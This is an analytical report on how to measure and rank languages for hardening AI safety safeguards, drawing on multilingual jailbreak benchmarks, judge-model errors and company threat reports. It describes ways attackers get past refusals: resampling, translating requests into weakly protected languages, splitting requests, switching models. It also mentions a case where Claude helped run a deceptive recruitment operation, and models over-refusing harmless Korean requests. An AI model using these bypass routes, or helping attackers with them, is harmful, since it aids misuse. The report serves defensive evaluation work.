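Models answer with some randomness, so a harmful request that is refused once may be answered on a later attempt. Suppose that in language A a model always answers 10% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while in language B it answers each request 10% of the time. The measured bypass rate is 10% in both. Someone who sends one request ten times still has a 10% chance of getting an answer in language A, but in language B the chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, if the attempts are independent. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where they more often refused a request on some attempts and answered it on others. The average bypass rate therefore probably understates how weak safeguards in these languages are against a persistent attacker.

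Sampling several answers to each request also makes the averages more reliable. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true differences between models. Those differences accounted for only 24% of the variation with one answer per request and 73% with ten. The institutes' joint test used one answer per request in each language, after a few consistency checks in English, Japanese and Mandarin.

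If testers take only the requests that a model handled safely in English and count how many draw an unsafe answer in another language, they can only find languages that do worse than English, because they have already excluded the English failures. Randomness in the model's answers can also make a language look weaker than English when it isn't. If a model has a 10% chance of answering any harmful request, whatever the language, then about 10% of the requests it refused in English will get an answer in Yoruba. Repeating those requests in English would give about the same rate, so testers should subtract it before attributing the remainder to language.

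Welo Data ran the widest of the new tests, in 79 languages, and found that models that seemed safe in English often gave unsafe answers in low-resource languages. Welo Data (2026) reported the largest rises in unsafe answers in the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Swahili, and the Nilo-Saharan family. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025) found smaller gaps for Austronesian and Indo-European languages, and no meaningful difference by word order. If this held up, a developer could test one or two languages per family and estimate the risk in the others. But some of the difference between families may come from poor translations, which are more likely in languages with little text. Welo Data also sells language data, so it has a commercial interest in large gaps. And Javanese, where Zhang and colleagues found the most isolated holes, is in the Austronesian family, where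 Welo Data found smaller gaps. Language family looks like a reasonable way to spread out a first round of tests, but not a good reason to leave languages untested.

Even carefully made test sets contain bad translations. MultiJail's translations were supposed to be done by native speakers, but when native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of them for Zhang and colleagues, they found problems in 106, or 11%. One request about hot-wiring a car had become a request about warming it up. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across the whole set, but bad translations turned up among the most extreme values far more often than chance would predict. They barely change a language's average, but they can produce some of its most alarming individual results, which a team worried about catastrophic misuse would look at first.

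The original English requests had flaws too. An automated check rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one from someone asking how to stop criminals from using their credit card. Refusing that request still counts as safe behavior.

The next source of error is the judge, the model that researchers use to grade answers because nobody can read 1.9 million of them. In the joint test, Vij and colleagues found that such a judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or less. Japanese is a well-resourced language, so scarce text cannot be the whole explanation. Most often, the answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge rated it acceptable. This error hides more failures in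 some languages than in others. Most languages in the test were within 10 to 15 points of English, so a judge that misgrades 15% of answers in one of them could easily change the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues found better agreement between their judge and the people checking it, between 93% and 97% on 300 answers, but the checkers relied on Google Translate for six of the ten languages. The absolute bypass rates still depended on the judge. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the measured rate for one GPT model from 6.6% to 9.7%. Lee and colleagues found that a panel of three judges chosen for its accuracy on the English tasks did much worse on the fully Korean ones. Its score, which combines missed harms and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.75.

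Limits on answer length can also distort comparisons. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and many scripts need more tokens than English for the same content. A cap such as the 768 tokens in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* cuts off more of the non-English answers, which makes them look less harmful than the full answers would have.

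Many tests are also too small to rank languages. In the test of Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave five to eight unsafe answers to 75 requests in each of the five languages other than English. The rate was 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali and 6.7% in Tagalog, a difference of three answers. Telling a true rate of 7% from one of 11% takes about 800 requests per language, by the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Using the same requests in every language reduces that number somewhat. Collecting more answers to the same 75 requests helps only up to a point, because those requests may be unrepresentative.

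### Whether the answers would help anyone

Shen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models gave both harmful and irrelevant answers more often in low-resource languages. A bypass rate counts the harmful answers but doesn't measure their quality.

The drop in quality can be severe in small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to summarise, in English, the goal of harmful requests. The models got 99.2% of the goals right when the request was in English and between 10.0% and 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers also fell, from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across those four. The lower rate may not mean better safety, because genuine refusals made up only 23.3% to 60.8% of the harmless answers in six other languages, compared with 70.1% in English. Many of the other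 harmless answers came from models that had tried to do the task and failed.

If an answer is harmless only because the model failed to understand the request, that protection disappears as soon as the model improves. A developer should therefore record why each harmless answer was harmless, and treat failures of understanding as a warning about the next model.

Larger models understand more, but their harmful answers can still be of lower quality outside English. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still produced less harmful content in Korean than in English. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, two small models' harmful answers to disguised requests scored 51 and 55 out of 100 outside English, compared with 73 for both in English. The cap on length probably accounts for some of the gap.

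A ranking for catastrophic misuse should therefore use the useful-bypass rate, which is the bypass rate multiplied by the share of answers obtained through bypasses that are good enough to help an attacker. The figures in this table are invented.

| Language | Bypass rate | Usable share of the answers that get through | Useful-bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |

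Language A looks three times as dangerous as language B on bypass rates alone, but only a third more dangerous after accounting for the quality of the answers. A developer might reasonably harden B first if B were easier to cover. If only 25% of the answers in A were usable, its useful-bypass rate would be 7.5% and B would rank first on risk alone. But if the developer's next model wrote better in A, so that 70% of the answers were usable, the rate would rise to 21% with no change to the safeguards.

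The usable share has to be measured on the answers that got past the safeguards. General scores for how well a model writes a language may overstate it, because a model may give vaguer answers to harmful requests than to ordinary ones. For catastrophic misuse, the natural standard for a usable answer is uplift, meaning how much it helps an attacker beyond public sources in any language they could read or translate. Some scores already combine how often answers get through with how usable they are. The checklist score in *ROK-FORTRESS* is zero for a refusal and low for a vague answer, so multiplying it by a usable share would count quality twice.

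For an attacker willing to switch languages, only the highest useful-bypass rate on the list would matter.

### A procedure for measuring

A developer or institute that wants figures it can rank on could work through the following steps.

1. Test the model alone and the deployed product separately. Filters can create a language gap that the model does not have. Talokar and colleagues added OpenAI's general moderation filter to Qwen3-Next, and it cut the completion of harmful tasks by 12.5% in English, 17.2% in French and 2.4% in Telugu. A filter from Meta managed 3.8% in English and an average of 0.7% in the other six languages. An institute that tests only the product would not know which layer to fix, and one that tests only the model could miss the weakness.

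2. Use the same requests in English and in every other language, and report direct and disguised requests separately. Native speakers should also write some of the disguised requests from scratch, since translated ones can lose their force.

3. Have native speakers check each translation before the test. They should discard requests that no longer ask for the same thing, and requests that were harmless to begin with.

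4. Collect at least ten answers per request, with a length limit generous enough for every script. Report the average bypass rate, and also the share of requests that got through at least once.

5. Have people grade a sample of answers in every language, both for whether the answer is harmful and for whether it would be useful. If the automated judge disagrees with them much more in one language than in English, correct that language's figures or have people grade more of it.

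6. Compare every result with English, including results on harmless requests. Lee and colleagues found that some models refused harmless Korean requests up to about twice as often as the English versions. That would make Korean look well protected, but its speakers would be getting a worse product, and the safeguard would not be telling good requests from bad ones any better.

Testing 30 languages with 300 requests each, ten answers per request and two versions of the system produces 180,000 answers. If people grade 2% of them, that is 3,600 answers, or 120 per language, which would take a fluent reader a few days if the subject is fraud and much longer if it is biology. The cost of expert graders will usually limit the size of the test well before the cost of computing does.

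Whether a language ranks seventh or ninth means little, because samples of this size can support little more than a few broad bands. The results are also dated. The newest models that Zhang, Lee, Talokar and their colleagues tested came out around the end of 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. The method still applies to current models, as does the warning that weak languages differ from model to model.

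### From general harms to weapons and cyberattacks

Most of these results concern general harms. MultiJail has 18 categories, of which weapons are one. The agent study drew on tasks in 11 categories of harm. The institutes tested privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Only *ROK-FORTRESS* includes more than a few CBRN tasks, and 120 of its 389 tasks in that group concern explosives. Anyone who ranks languages by these figures is assuming that if safeguards fail easily on fraud in a language, they also fail easily on nerve agents.

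Some evidence supports the assumption. Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain many separate results, and found that one general trait dominated. Models that refused one kind of harm tended to refuse the others. The leading trait was 7.4 times as strong as the next on MultiJail but only 3.3 times as strong on XSafety, just over the team's preset minimum of 3. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, switching to Korean lowered harm scores in all four subject areas, though by less for CBRN and explosives (7.9 points) than for the others (11 to 13).

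The factor analysis mainly shows that a safer model is safer across subjects. It does not establish that a language's rank on fraud matches its rank on virology. The same study found that gaps peculiar to one language tended to cluster in particular subjects, including weapons.

Developers also protect biology, chemistry and cyber with extra classifiers. If those classifiers were trained on many languages, a language that does badly on general tests may still be well protected in these subjects. If they were trained mostly on English, the gap between English and other languages could be wider than general tests suggest. This second case is plausible, since the Frontier Model Forum says that safety training outside English is rare. Outsiders cannot use public benchmarks to find out which case is true, because those benchmarks were not written to trigger these classifiers.

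Usefulness probably also varies by subject. An insult only has to be fluent to do harm, but help with a biological weapon needs a long series of correct technical steps, and a model that is slightly unreliable in a language may get enough of them wrong to make the answer worthless. General tests would then exaggerate the danger of low-resource languages for biology and chemistry. Cyberattacks may be different, because the useful output is often code, which looks much the same whatever the language of the request. Talokar and colleagues found that their three agents scored between 70 and 79 out of 100 on harmless tasks in all seven languages, with similar scores in Telugu and English. The share of usable answers might therefore stay high in many more languages for cyber than for biology, and a developer could need a separate ranking for each.

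Grading is also harder for CBRN and explosives. Automated judges in *ROK-FORTRESS* were least accurate on these topics, where the best judge scored 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the best judge on political violence.

A practical compromise is to test in two stages. The developer runs general tests in every language in which the model is competent, perhaps 40, then runs secure CBRN and cyber tests in the ten with the worst results and in five picked at random from the other 30. If the random five are about as weak on CBRN as the ten, the general tests are a poor guide to CBRN weaknesses, and the developer needs to run the secure tests in many more languages.

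## Ranking by where threat actors operate, and what changes if they switch languages

A weak safeguard leads to catastrophe only if somebody who wants to cause mass harm finds it. Very few chatbot users want that, and those who do are probably concentrated in certain languages. A developer could therefore identify the languages that likely attackers use and harden those first.

Suppose 200 would-be attackers write in one language, where the useful-bypass rate is 2%, and five write in another, where it is 12%. If everyone makes one request, the 200 get usable help four times on average and the five get it 0.6 times. The first language is more dangerous, even though it is better protected, because so many more attackers use it.

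People tend to work in the language they know best, especially on a hard technical subject, so hardening attackers' own language disrupts how they would normally work. The Frontier Model Forum's criterion of "regional threat activity" presumably rests on similar reasoning. Outsiders can estimate where threat actors operate from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned and from the historical record of CBRN incidents.

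### Languages and countries in the threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyber cases include a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, a group of Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, and two French speakers running separate operations. An Iran-linked actor modified a password-stealing tool over several Persian-language sessions. A group that spoke Russian and Ukrainian sold fake access to Claude and stole its customers' credentials. Anthropic also describes six cases of conventional weapons development, procurement or intelligence gathering, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service.

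OpenAI's cases overlap with these. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes malware developers who worked in Russian, Korean and Chinese, and scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In the June 2025 edition, four of the ten cases probably came from China, and others came from Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds two groups of accounts, probably in China, whose operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese.

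The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI to find software vulnerabilities. Suspected Russia-linked attackers disguised malware with AI-generated code and aimed it at Ukrainian organisations. Influence operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI to produce political material. *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google's AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant* (McCann, 2026) reports that Google's February edition named state-sponsored groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

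The table sorts this evidence by language and compares it with the seven languages of Anthropic's single-turn tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Language | What the companies report | Did the actors write to the model in it? | Among Anthropic's seven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Influence operations, malware, surveillance, weapons documents | Yes | Yes |
| Russian | Espionage, malware, influence operations | Yes | Yes |
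| Korean | Malware development | Yes | Yes |
| Persian | Malware development | Yes | No |
| French | Two cyber operators who speak it | Unclear | Yes |
| Ukrainian | One criminal group that speaks it alongside Russian | Unclear | No |
| Arabic | Actors in Yemen and Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Yes |

Persian is the clearest gap. All three companies name Iran, but Persian is not among Anthropic's seven languages or AILuminate's current or planned ones. A developer who chose languages by where attackers operate would add Persian and would have little reason to test Hindi, which Anthropic does test. Chinese, Russian, Korean and Persian all have far more text online than the usual cut-off for a low-resource language. Hausa and Yoruba would rarely be chosen this way, even if their safeguards were very weak.

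### What a count of banned accounts leaves out

Ranking languages by how often they come up in these reports would be a mistake. Anthropic says its case studies are not typical misuse, because it picked the most notable and novel operations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger set, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But this set was also selected, since it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, and the data are anonymised.

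Anthropic found those accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, and both may work less well in some languages. Suppose 100 people misuse a model in Russian and 100 in Hausa, and the company catches 50 of the Russian speakers and ten of the Hausa speakers. Anyone who ranked languages by those counts would spend the money on Russian, where detection is already better. If it went to hiring Russian-speaking investigators, they would then find even more Russian cases.

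The companies' country restrictions also affect who gets caught. OpenAI does not allow access from China or North Korea, and Anthropic excludes some regions, so a user there breaks the rules by logging in. In two of Anthropic's five biology cases, the biology classifier did little to impede the research, and Anthropic banned the accounts for getting around its regional restrictions. If a scientist had done the same work in a permitted country, the company would have had one less reason to act. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could not have found anyone outside those institutions.

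Most of the cases also involve harms that are real but not catastrophic, such as scams, surveillance and influence operations. Even within cyber, 560 of the 832 actors used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading through a network after breaking in). The share of actors rated medium risk or higher did rise from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

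Anthropic's biology cases come closest to catastrophic misuse, but outsiders such as a foundation or a foreign safety institute cannot use them to rank languages. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and biological agents because the people involved are working scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm. It can presumably see which languages they wrote in and could use that in its own ranking.

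### An attacker's country is not the language of the prompt

Even a complete list of the countries where threat actors operate would be an unreliable guide to the languages they use. OpenAI investigated scammers, probably based in Cambodia, who staged a WhatsApp conversation among fake investors for a target in the United States. They had translated the whole conversation from Chinese, so a developer who hardened Khmer, Cambodia's main language, would have missed them. The Korean-speaking malware developers behaved much like known North Korean groups, but OpenAI could not confirm where they were from.

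An account's apparent location can also be misleading. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, relayed its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. Other attackers steal the API keys that paying customers use to access a model, so their traffic looks like the customers' own.

Attackers may also want answers in a language other than the one they write in. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for text in English, Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese. The operators of "Stop News", a Russian influence campaign, entered Russian texts, asked for video scripts based on them, and had the scripts translated into French. A developer who tests Russian requests only with Russian answers would miss this kind of use.

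Language may matter even less when the model works as an agent. Four-fifths of the actors Guru and colleagues studied misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code on a user's computer. An attacker might type a few sentences in Russian, but most of the text after that is code, computer output and the agent's notes, much of it probably in English. Safeguards that check only the attacker's messages would depend heavily on how well they work in Russian, while those that read the whole session can also use the rest of the text.

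### The record of CBRN incidents

For CBRN weapons, the best public record of past perpetrators is probably the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database, which Binder and Ackerman introduced in *Pick Your POICN* (2021). It covers attempts since 1990 by ideologically motivated groups and individuals to obtain or use such weapons, including plots that never led to an attack. Most of its several hundred incidents involve chemicals, and very few caused mass casualties.

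The best-known perpetrators of that period did not share a language. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Islamic State used chlorine and sulphur mustard in Iraq and Syria. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Al-Qaeda's leaders spoke Arabic, but their anthrax project in Afghanistan relied on a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian with an American science degree. Both may well have done much of their technical reading in English.

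There are too few serious cases to support a ranking. Before 1995, an analyst going by past attacks would have had little reason to put Japanese near the top. The absence of past attacks is also weak evidence of low risk. If an event has not happened in *n* years, its true annual rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty years without a mass-casualty attack by speakers of a given language is therefore compatible with a rate of one attack per decade.

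The database also covers only non-state actors, while most of Anthropic's biology cases involve research with some state connection, so the two sources describe largely different people. Aum and al-Qaeda both depended on recruits with scientific training. If AI models reduce the need for such recruits, the next perpetrators may come from places where nobody has tried this before.

### Attackers respond to defences

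The main objection to ranking languages by where threat actors operate is that attackers can switch languages. Free translation tools cover many languages, so a Russian speaker whose request fails in Russian can send it in Swahili without knowing any Swahili. A switching attacker will use translation to send requests in whichever language has the weakest safeguards, so the language they speak doesn't help in deciding which one to harden.

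Many analysts who rank buildings and cities by their risk of terrorist attack have used the formula *risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*. The same formula can rank languages. Threat is the share of attackers who use a language, vulnerability is its useful-bypass rate, and consequence is the harm that follows a success. Consequence is about the same for every language, since a nerve agent is equally deadly whatever language the instructions were in. The ranking therefore depends on threat times vulnerability.

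Cox criticised this method in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). Attackers choose targets partly by how vulnerable they are, so an analyst cannot estimate threat separately from vulnerability before multiplying the two. A language that no attacker uses today gets a threat score of zero, and hence a risk score of zero, however weak its safeguards. The risk scores also cannot be added together, because the benefit of protecting one target depends on which others the defender has protected. Cox favoured models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that holds up best.

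Powell analyzed how to allocate a limited defense budget in *Defending Against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007). In his basic case, protecting one site does nothing for the others. The defender should spend on the site that offers the attacker most until it is no more attractive than the next one, then spend on both together, and so on until the money runs out. A developer whose attackers can switch languages would likewise start with the language that has the highest useful-bypass rate, lower that rate to match the second-highest, and then lower both.

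Powell also considered threats that are partly strategic, such as disease, which can come from a bioterrorist or from a natural outbreak. A natural outbreak does not target the weakest defence. Neither does an attacker who will only ever write in Russian, so the threat-times-vulnerability formula works well against such people. The right ranking therefore depends on how many attackers would switch languages.

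Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied a defender who does not know which targets the attacker prefers. Protecting one place makes attacks on others more likely, so the defender sometimes does best to leave a less valuable place exposed and draw attackers towards it. This result does not carry over to languages, because a successful attack does the same harm in any language.

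Their finding about large numbers of targets does apply to languages. As the number of targets grows, the defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at a reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets stays limited. For a developer, the valuable targets are the languages in which the model can give usable help, perhaps several dozen today and more with each new model.

Bier and colleagues also found that one defender deciding how to protect all the targets does better than separate defenders each protecting their own. AI developers are separate defenders. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service sent the requests Claude refused to a competitor's model. So hardening a language in one model may do little if a similarly capable model has weak safeguards in that language.

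### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model supports three languages: English, a language R that many attackers speak, and a language W that no attacker currently uses and in which the model's safeguards are weak.

| Language | Useful-bypass rate | Share of attackers using it now | Threat × vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| R | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
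| W | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The developer can harden only one language, which would reduce the attack success rate in that language to 2%. Ranking by threat times vulnerability puts R first and W last. This ranking is correct if no attacker switches languages. Out of 1,000 attackers making one request each, 24 succeed in R and eight in English, for a total of 32. Hardening R would cut the total to 20, while hardening W would leave it unchanged.

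Now suppose a fraction *f* of the attackers, drawn equally from the R and English users, will switch to whichever language is weakest. That is currently W, where they succeed 12% of the time.

- Hardening R helps only against attackers who use R and will not switch. Their success rate falls by two percentage points, so the overall gain is 0.6 × 0.02 × (1 − *f*), or 0.012(1 − *f*).
- Hardening W sends the switching attackers to R, which is now the weakest language, at 4%. Their success rate falls from 12% to 4%, so the overall gain is 0.08*f*. Nothing changes for anyone else.

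The two gains are equal when 0.08*f* = 0.012(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.012/0.092, or about 13%. Above that share, W comes first.

| Share who switch | Attackers who succeed now | After hardening R | After hardening W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 13% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 3.6% |

The break-even share is low because W is so much weaker than R. If W's rate were 6%, hardening it would gain only 0.02*f*, and the break-even share would be about 38%. A developer should therefore recalculate the share from its own rates.

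The benefit of hardening a language also depends on the order of the work, as Cox's criticism implies. If 20% of attackers switch languages, hardening R saves 0.96 percentage points when done first and 1.36 points when done after W, because by then the switching attackers are using R as well.

If another weak language, X, is also at 12%, hardening W alone achieves nothing, because every switching attacker can use X. A developer with money for one language should then harden R, whatever the value of *f*. With money for two, it should harden both W and X once *f* passes the same 13%. If there were ten such languages, the switching attackers' success rate would not fall until the developer had hardened all ten. It may then be better to improve all ten a little than to fully harden three, if partial improvements are possible.

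Powell's model also allows for defences that protect every site at once, such as border control or intelligence work. For AI models, the nearest equivalents are account monitoring and restricted access to the riskiest capabilities. If such a measure stopped a quarter of successes in every language, it would save 1.1 percentage points at the break-even point, slightly more than hardening either R or W.

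### Why English sets the cut-off

An attacker who can switch languages can always use English. Most models work at least as well in English as in any other language, and much of the world's scientific literature is in English. If a language's useful-bypass rate is no higher than the English rate, this attacker has no reason to choose it, and hardening it further does nothing to stop them.

Suppose a fourth language, K, has a useful-bypass rate of 1%, against 2% in English. Halving K's rate to 0.5% would not affect attackers who switch languages, because they would already do better in English. It would still help against attackers who write only in K, so K could stay on a list based on where threat actors operate. But against attackers who switch, the developer needs to consider only languages with a higher rate than English.

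This cut-off shortens the list considerably, because answers tend to be less usable in languages with little text. If 8% of harmful requests get through in some language and a fifth of the answers are usable, its useful-bypass rate is 1.6%. If 2.1% get through in English and 95% of the answers are usable, the English rate is 2.0%. An attacker who can switch languages would then do better in English, even though nearly four times as many harmful requests get through in the other language. Zhang and colleagues found that safeguards failed most often in English for many model configurations, and for those, English may be the language to harden first.

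OpenAI has caught malware developers writing in Korean, so a ranking by threat actors should include it. But in *ROK-FORTRESS*, the closed models complied with direct harmful requests less often in Korean than in English, so hardening them further in Korean would probably do nothing to stop attackers who switch languages. The open-weight models complied more often in Korean and may need that hardening.

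The cut-off moves whenever English improves. If the developer brought English down to 1%, any language between 1% and 2% would become a better option than English for an attacker who switches languages. Once every language is level with English, the developer can worsen the attacker's best option only by improving all of them together, which makes defences that do not depend on language more attractive.

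The rule has an exception, because safeguards may fail on different requests in two languages with the same average failure rate. If failures in English and K are independent and the rate is 2% in each, an attacker who sends a request in both languages succeeds 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, of the time. If safeguards fail on the same requests in both, K adds nothing. Testers should therefore compare results request by request, and keep a language on the list if the model gives usable answers in it to dangerous questions that it refuses in English, even when the language's average looks fine.

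Sampling error also makes the cut-off uncertain. A language measured at 1.5% might really be weaker than English, so a cautious developer would drop only the languages that are clearly below the cut-off.

### How easily attackers can change languages

The example assumes that attackers lose nothing by switching languages, but defenders of a list based on threat actors can point out that translation loses technical detail. If each of 20 steps in a laboratory procedure has a 97% chance of surviving translation intact, all 20 survive only 54% of the time. W's useful-bypass rate already accounts for poor answers from the model, but not for detail lost when the attacker translates the request and the reply.

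Suppose translation loss halves the useful-bypass rate for anyone who does not speak the language. A switching attacker would then have a 6% rate in W. Hardening W would send R speakers back to R, at 4%, and English speakers back to English, at 2%. The average saving per switching attacker falls from 8 percentage points to 2.8, and the break-even share rises from 13% to 30%. If translation destroyed five-sixths of the value, the rate in W would be 2%, the same as in English, and nobody would gain by switching.

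Translation errors probably matter more in biology and chemistry than in cyber, where an attacker can run code to see whether it works. Numbers, units and chemical formulas translate well, but warnings, conditions and the order of steps depend on ordinary sentences.

Another reply is that attackers cannot check answers in a language they cannot read. The Stop News operators published a video with a French caption that used "ces" instead of "ses". ChatGPT's translation had the right word, so OpenAI concluded that somebody had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. A mistake like that does a propagandist little harm, but a similar mistake in a chemical synthesis could ruin it or injure the person attempting it.

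Some attackers can operate in a language they don't speak. Anthropic describes a China-based operation against Uyghurs in Syria whose operator did not speak Arabic. Claude wrote recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies in real time and played an expert who checked the deception for flaws, although it refused several of the most serious requests. This is weaker evidence about technical work, because outreach depends mostly on fluent messages. But a novice who cannot judge a virology protocol in his own language loses little by receiving it in one he cannot read. Being unable to check the output matters most to trained attackers, who could otherwise have spotted the errors.

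Switching languages may also attract attention. If an account has written in Russian for six months and suddenly asks about toxins in Yoruba, the developer has a reason to look. Languages with little traffic are easier to monitor, because investigators can review a larger share of the technical conversations in them. Most of the people they flag, though, will be ordinary students and scientists.

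A new account has no such history, and new accounts are easy to get. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the platform that served virologists, and its operator was back within days. Another banned account relayed messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. Several languages would be normal in such an account, so a change of language may be better evidence of reselling than of weapons work.

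The companies' cases show that attackers adapt to defences, though mostly by changing something other than language. The virologists' platform changed models. A researcher working on bird flu used only Anthropic's weaker models, because the safeguards on its stronger ones blocked the work. Iranian malware developers got further when they split their requests into small pieces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Changing models is often easier than working in a language one cannot read, so the share of attackers who switch languages may be well below the share who adapt in some way.

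Well-organised groups are the most likely to find a weak language. Anthropic caught an AI lab testing more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The lab then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Such a team could try 50 languages in an afternoon. But these teams also have the best alternatives to exploiting a weak language. OpenAI reports that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models run on local machines, where an American developer's safeguards do not apply in any language.

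A developer could estimate *f* from its own records. It could look at accounts it blocked while they were asking about CBRN weapons or serious cyberattacks, and calculate what share sent the same request in another language within the next week. This would probably underestimate *f*, because it misses people who open a new account that investigators cannot link to the old one. If the result is already above the break-even share for that model, the developer should start with the weakest language. If it is close to zero, the developer could ask testers who do not speak W to attempt secure CBRN tasks in it through translation, and compare their results with those of native speakers. The difference would show how much protection the language barrier gives, and whether attackers who do not yet switch would gain much by starting.

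## Ranking by number of speakers and by fairness

Most people who write to a model in Hausa or Bengali have no interest in weapons, but weak safeguards still expose them to everyday harm. A developer could rank languages by the number of these people or by how poorly the model now protects them, though either ranking depends on whom the developer counts.

### Three ways to count

The simplest count is everyone who speaks a language, whether they grew up with it or learned it later. Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, counts speakers this way, and the table gives some of its 2026 figures in millions.

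| Language | Grew up with it | All speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 372 | 1,493 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 988 | 1,183 |
| Hindi | 347 | 611 |
| Spanish | 487 | 561 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0 | 335 |
| French | 75 | 334 |
| Bengali | 234 | 274 |
| Portuguese | 252 | 269 |
| Indonesian | 78 | 255 |
| Urdu | 78 | 246 |
| Swahili | 4 | 95 |
| Hausa | 58 | 94 |

French ranks sixth by total speakers and about twentieth by native speakers. Swahili and Hausa have nearly the same number of total speakers, but Hausa has more than ten times as many native speakers.

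Published speaker counts can also differ widely. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) gave Swahili 18 million speakers, while *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) gave it 200 million. The higher figure would put Swahili next to Russian, and the lower one would leave it out of the top 35. Ethnologue lists Modern Standard Arabic separately from Egyptian Arabic (118 million speakers) and the other varieties that people speak at home, so adding them up counts many people twice.

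The second count is of people who use the model in the language. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, more than half of ChatGPT's active adult users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Mandarin and Hindi have more speakers than any of those three. Mandarin is missing from the top three because OpenAI does not allow access from China, and Hindi may be missing because many Hindi speakers write to ChatGPT in English.

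The number of users also changes quickly. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have increased their share of ChatGPT's users the most since July 2023. OpenAI compared only languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, so all three had at least that many, although none has 50 million speakers. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* puts the fastest growth in Africa and Asia. AiNews' *ChatGPT and Claude Usage Studies Reveal Shifting AI Adoption Patterns* reports that adoption grew four times as fast in low-income countries as in high-income ones, though presumably from a much smaller base. These figures cover one company's product, and another developer's users may be distributed quite differently.

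A developer that ranks languages by number of users will tend to favour those it already serves well. If its model writes poor Hausa, Hausa speakers will use it in English or not at all, and the low number of Hausa users will look like a reason to spend nothing on Hausa.

The third count is the number of people who have no better-protected language to fall back on. A Dutch speaker who gets a bad answer can often ask again in English, while many Hausa speakers cannot. Ethnologue's list does not include this count, so a developer would have to estimate it from census and literacy data or from a survey. Counting native speakers instead would be a mistake, because it would leave out about 91 million of Swahili's 95 million speakers. They grew up with another language, but for many of them it is probably a smaller one that the model handles even worse, which makes Swahili their best option.

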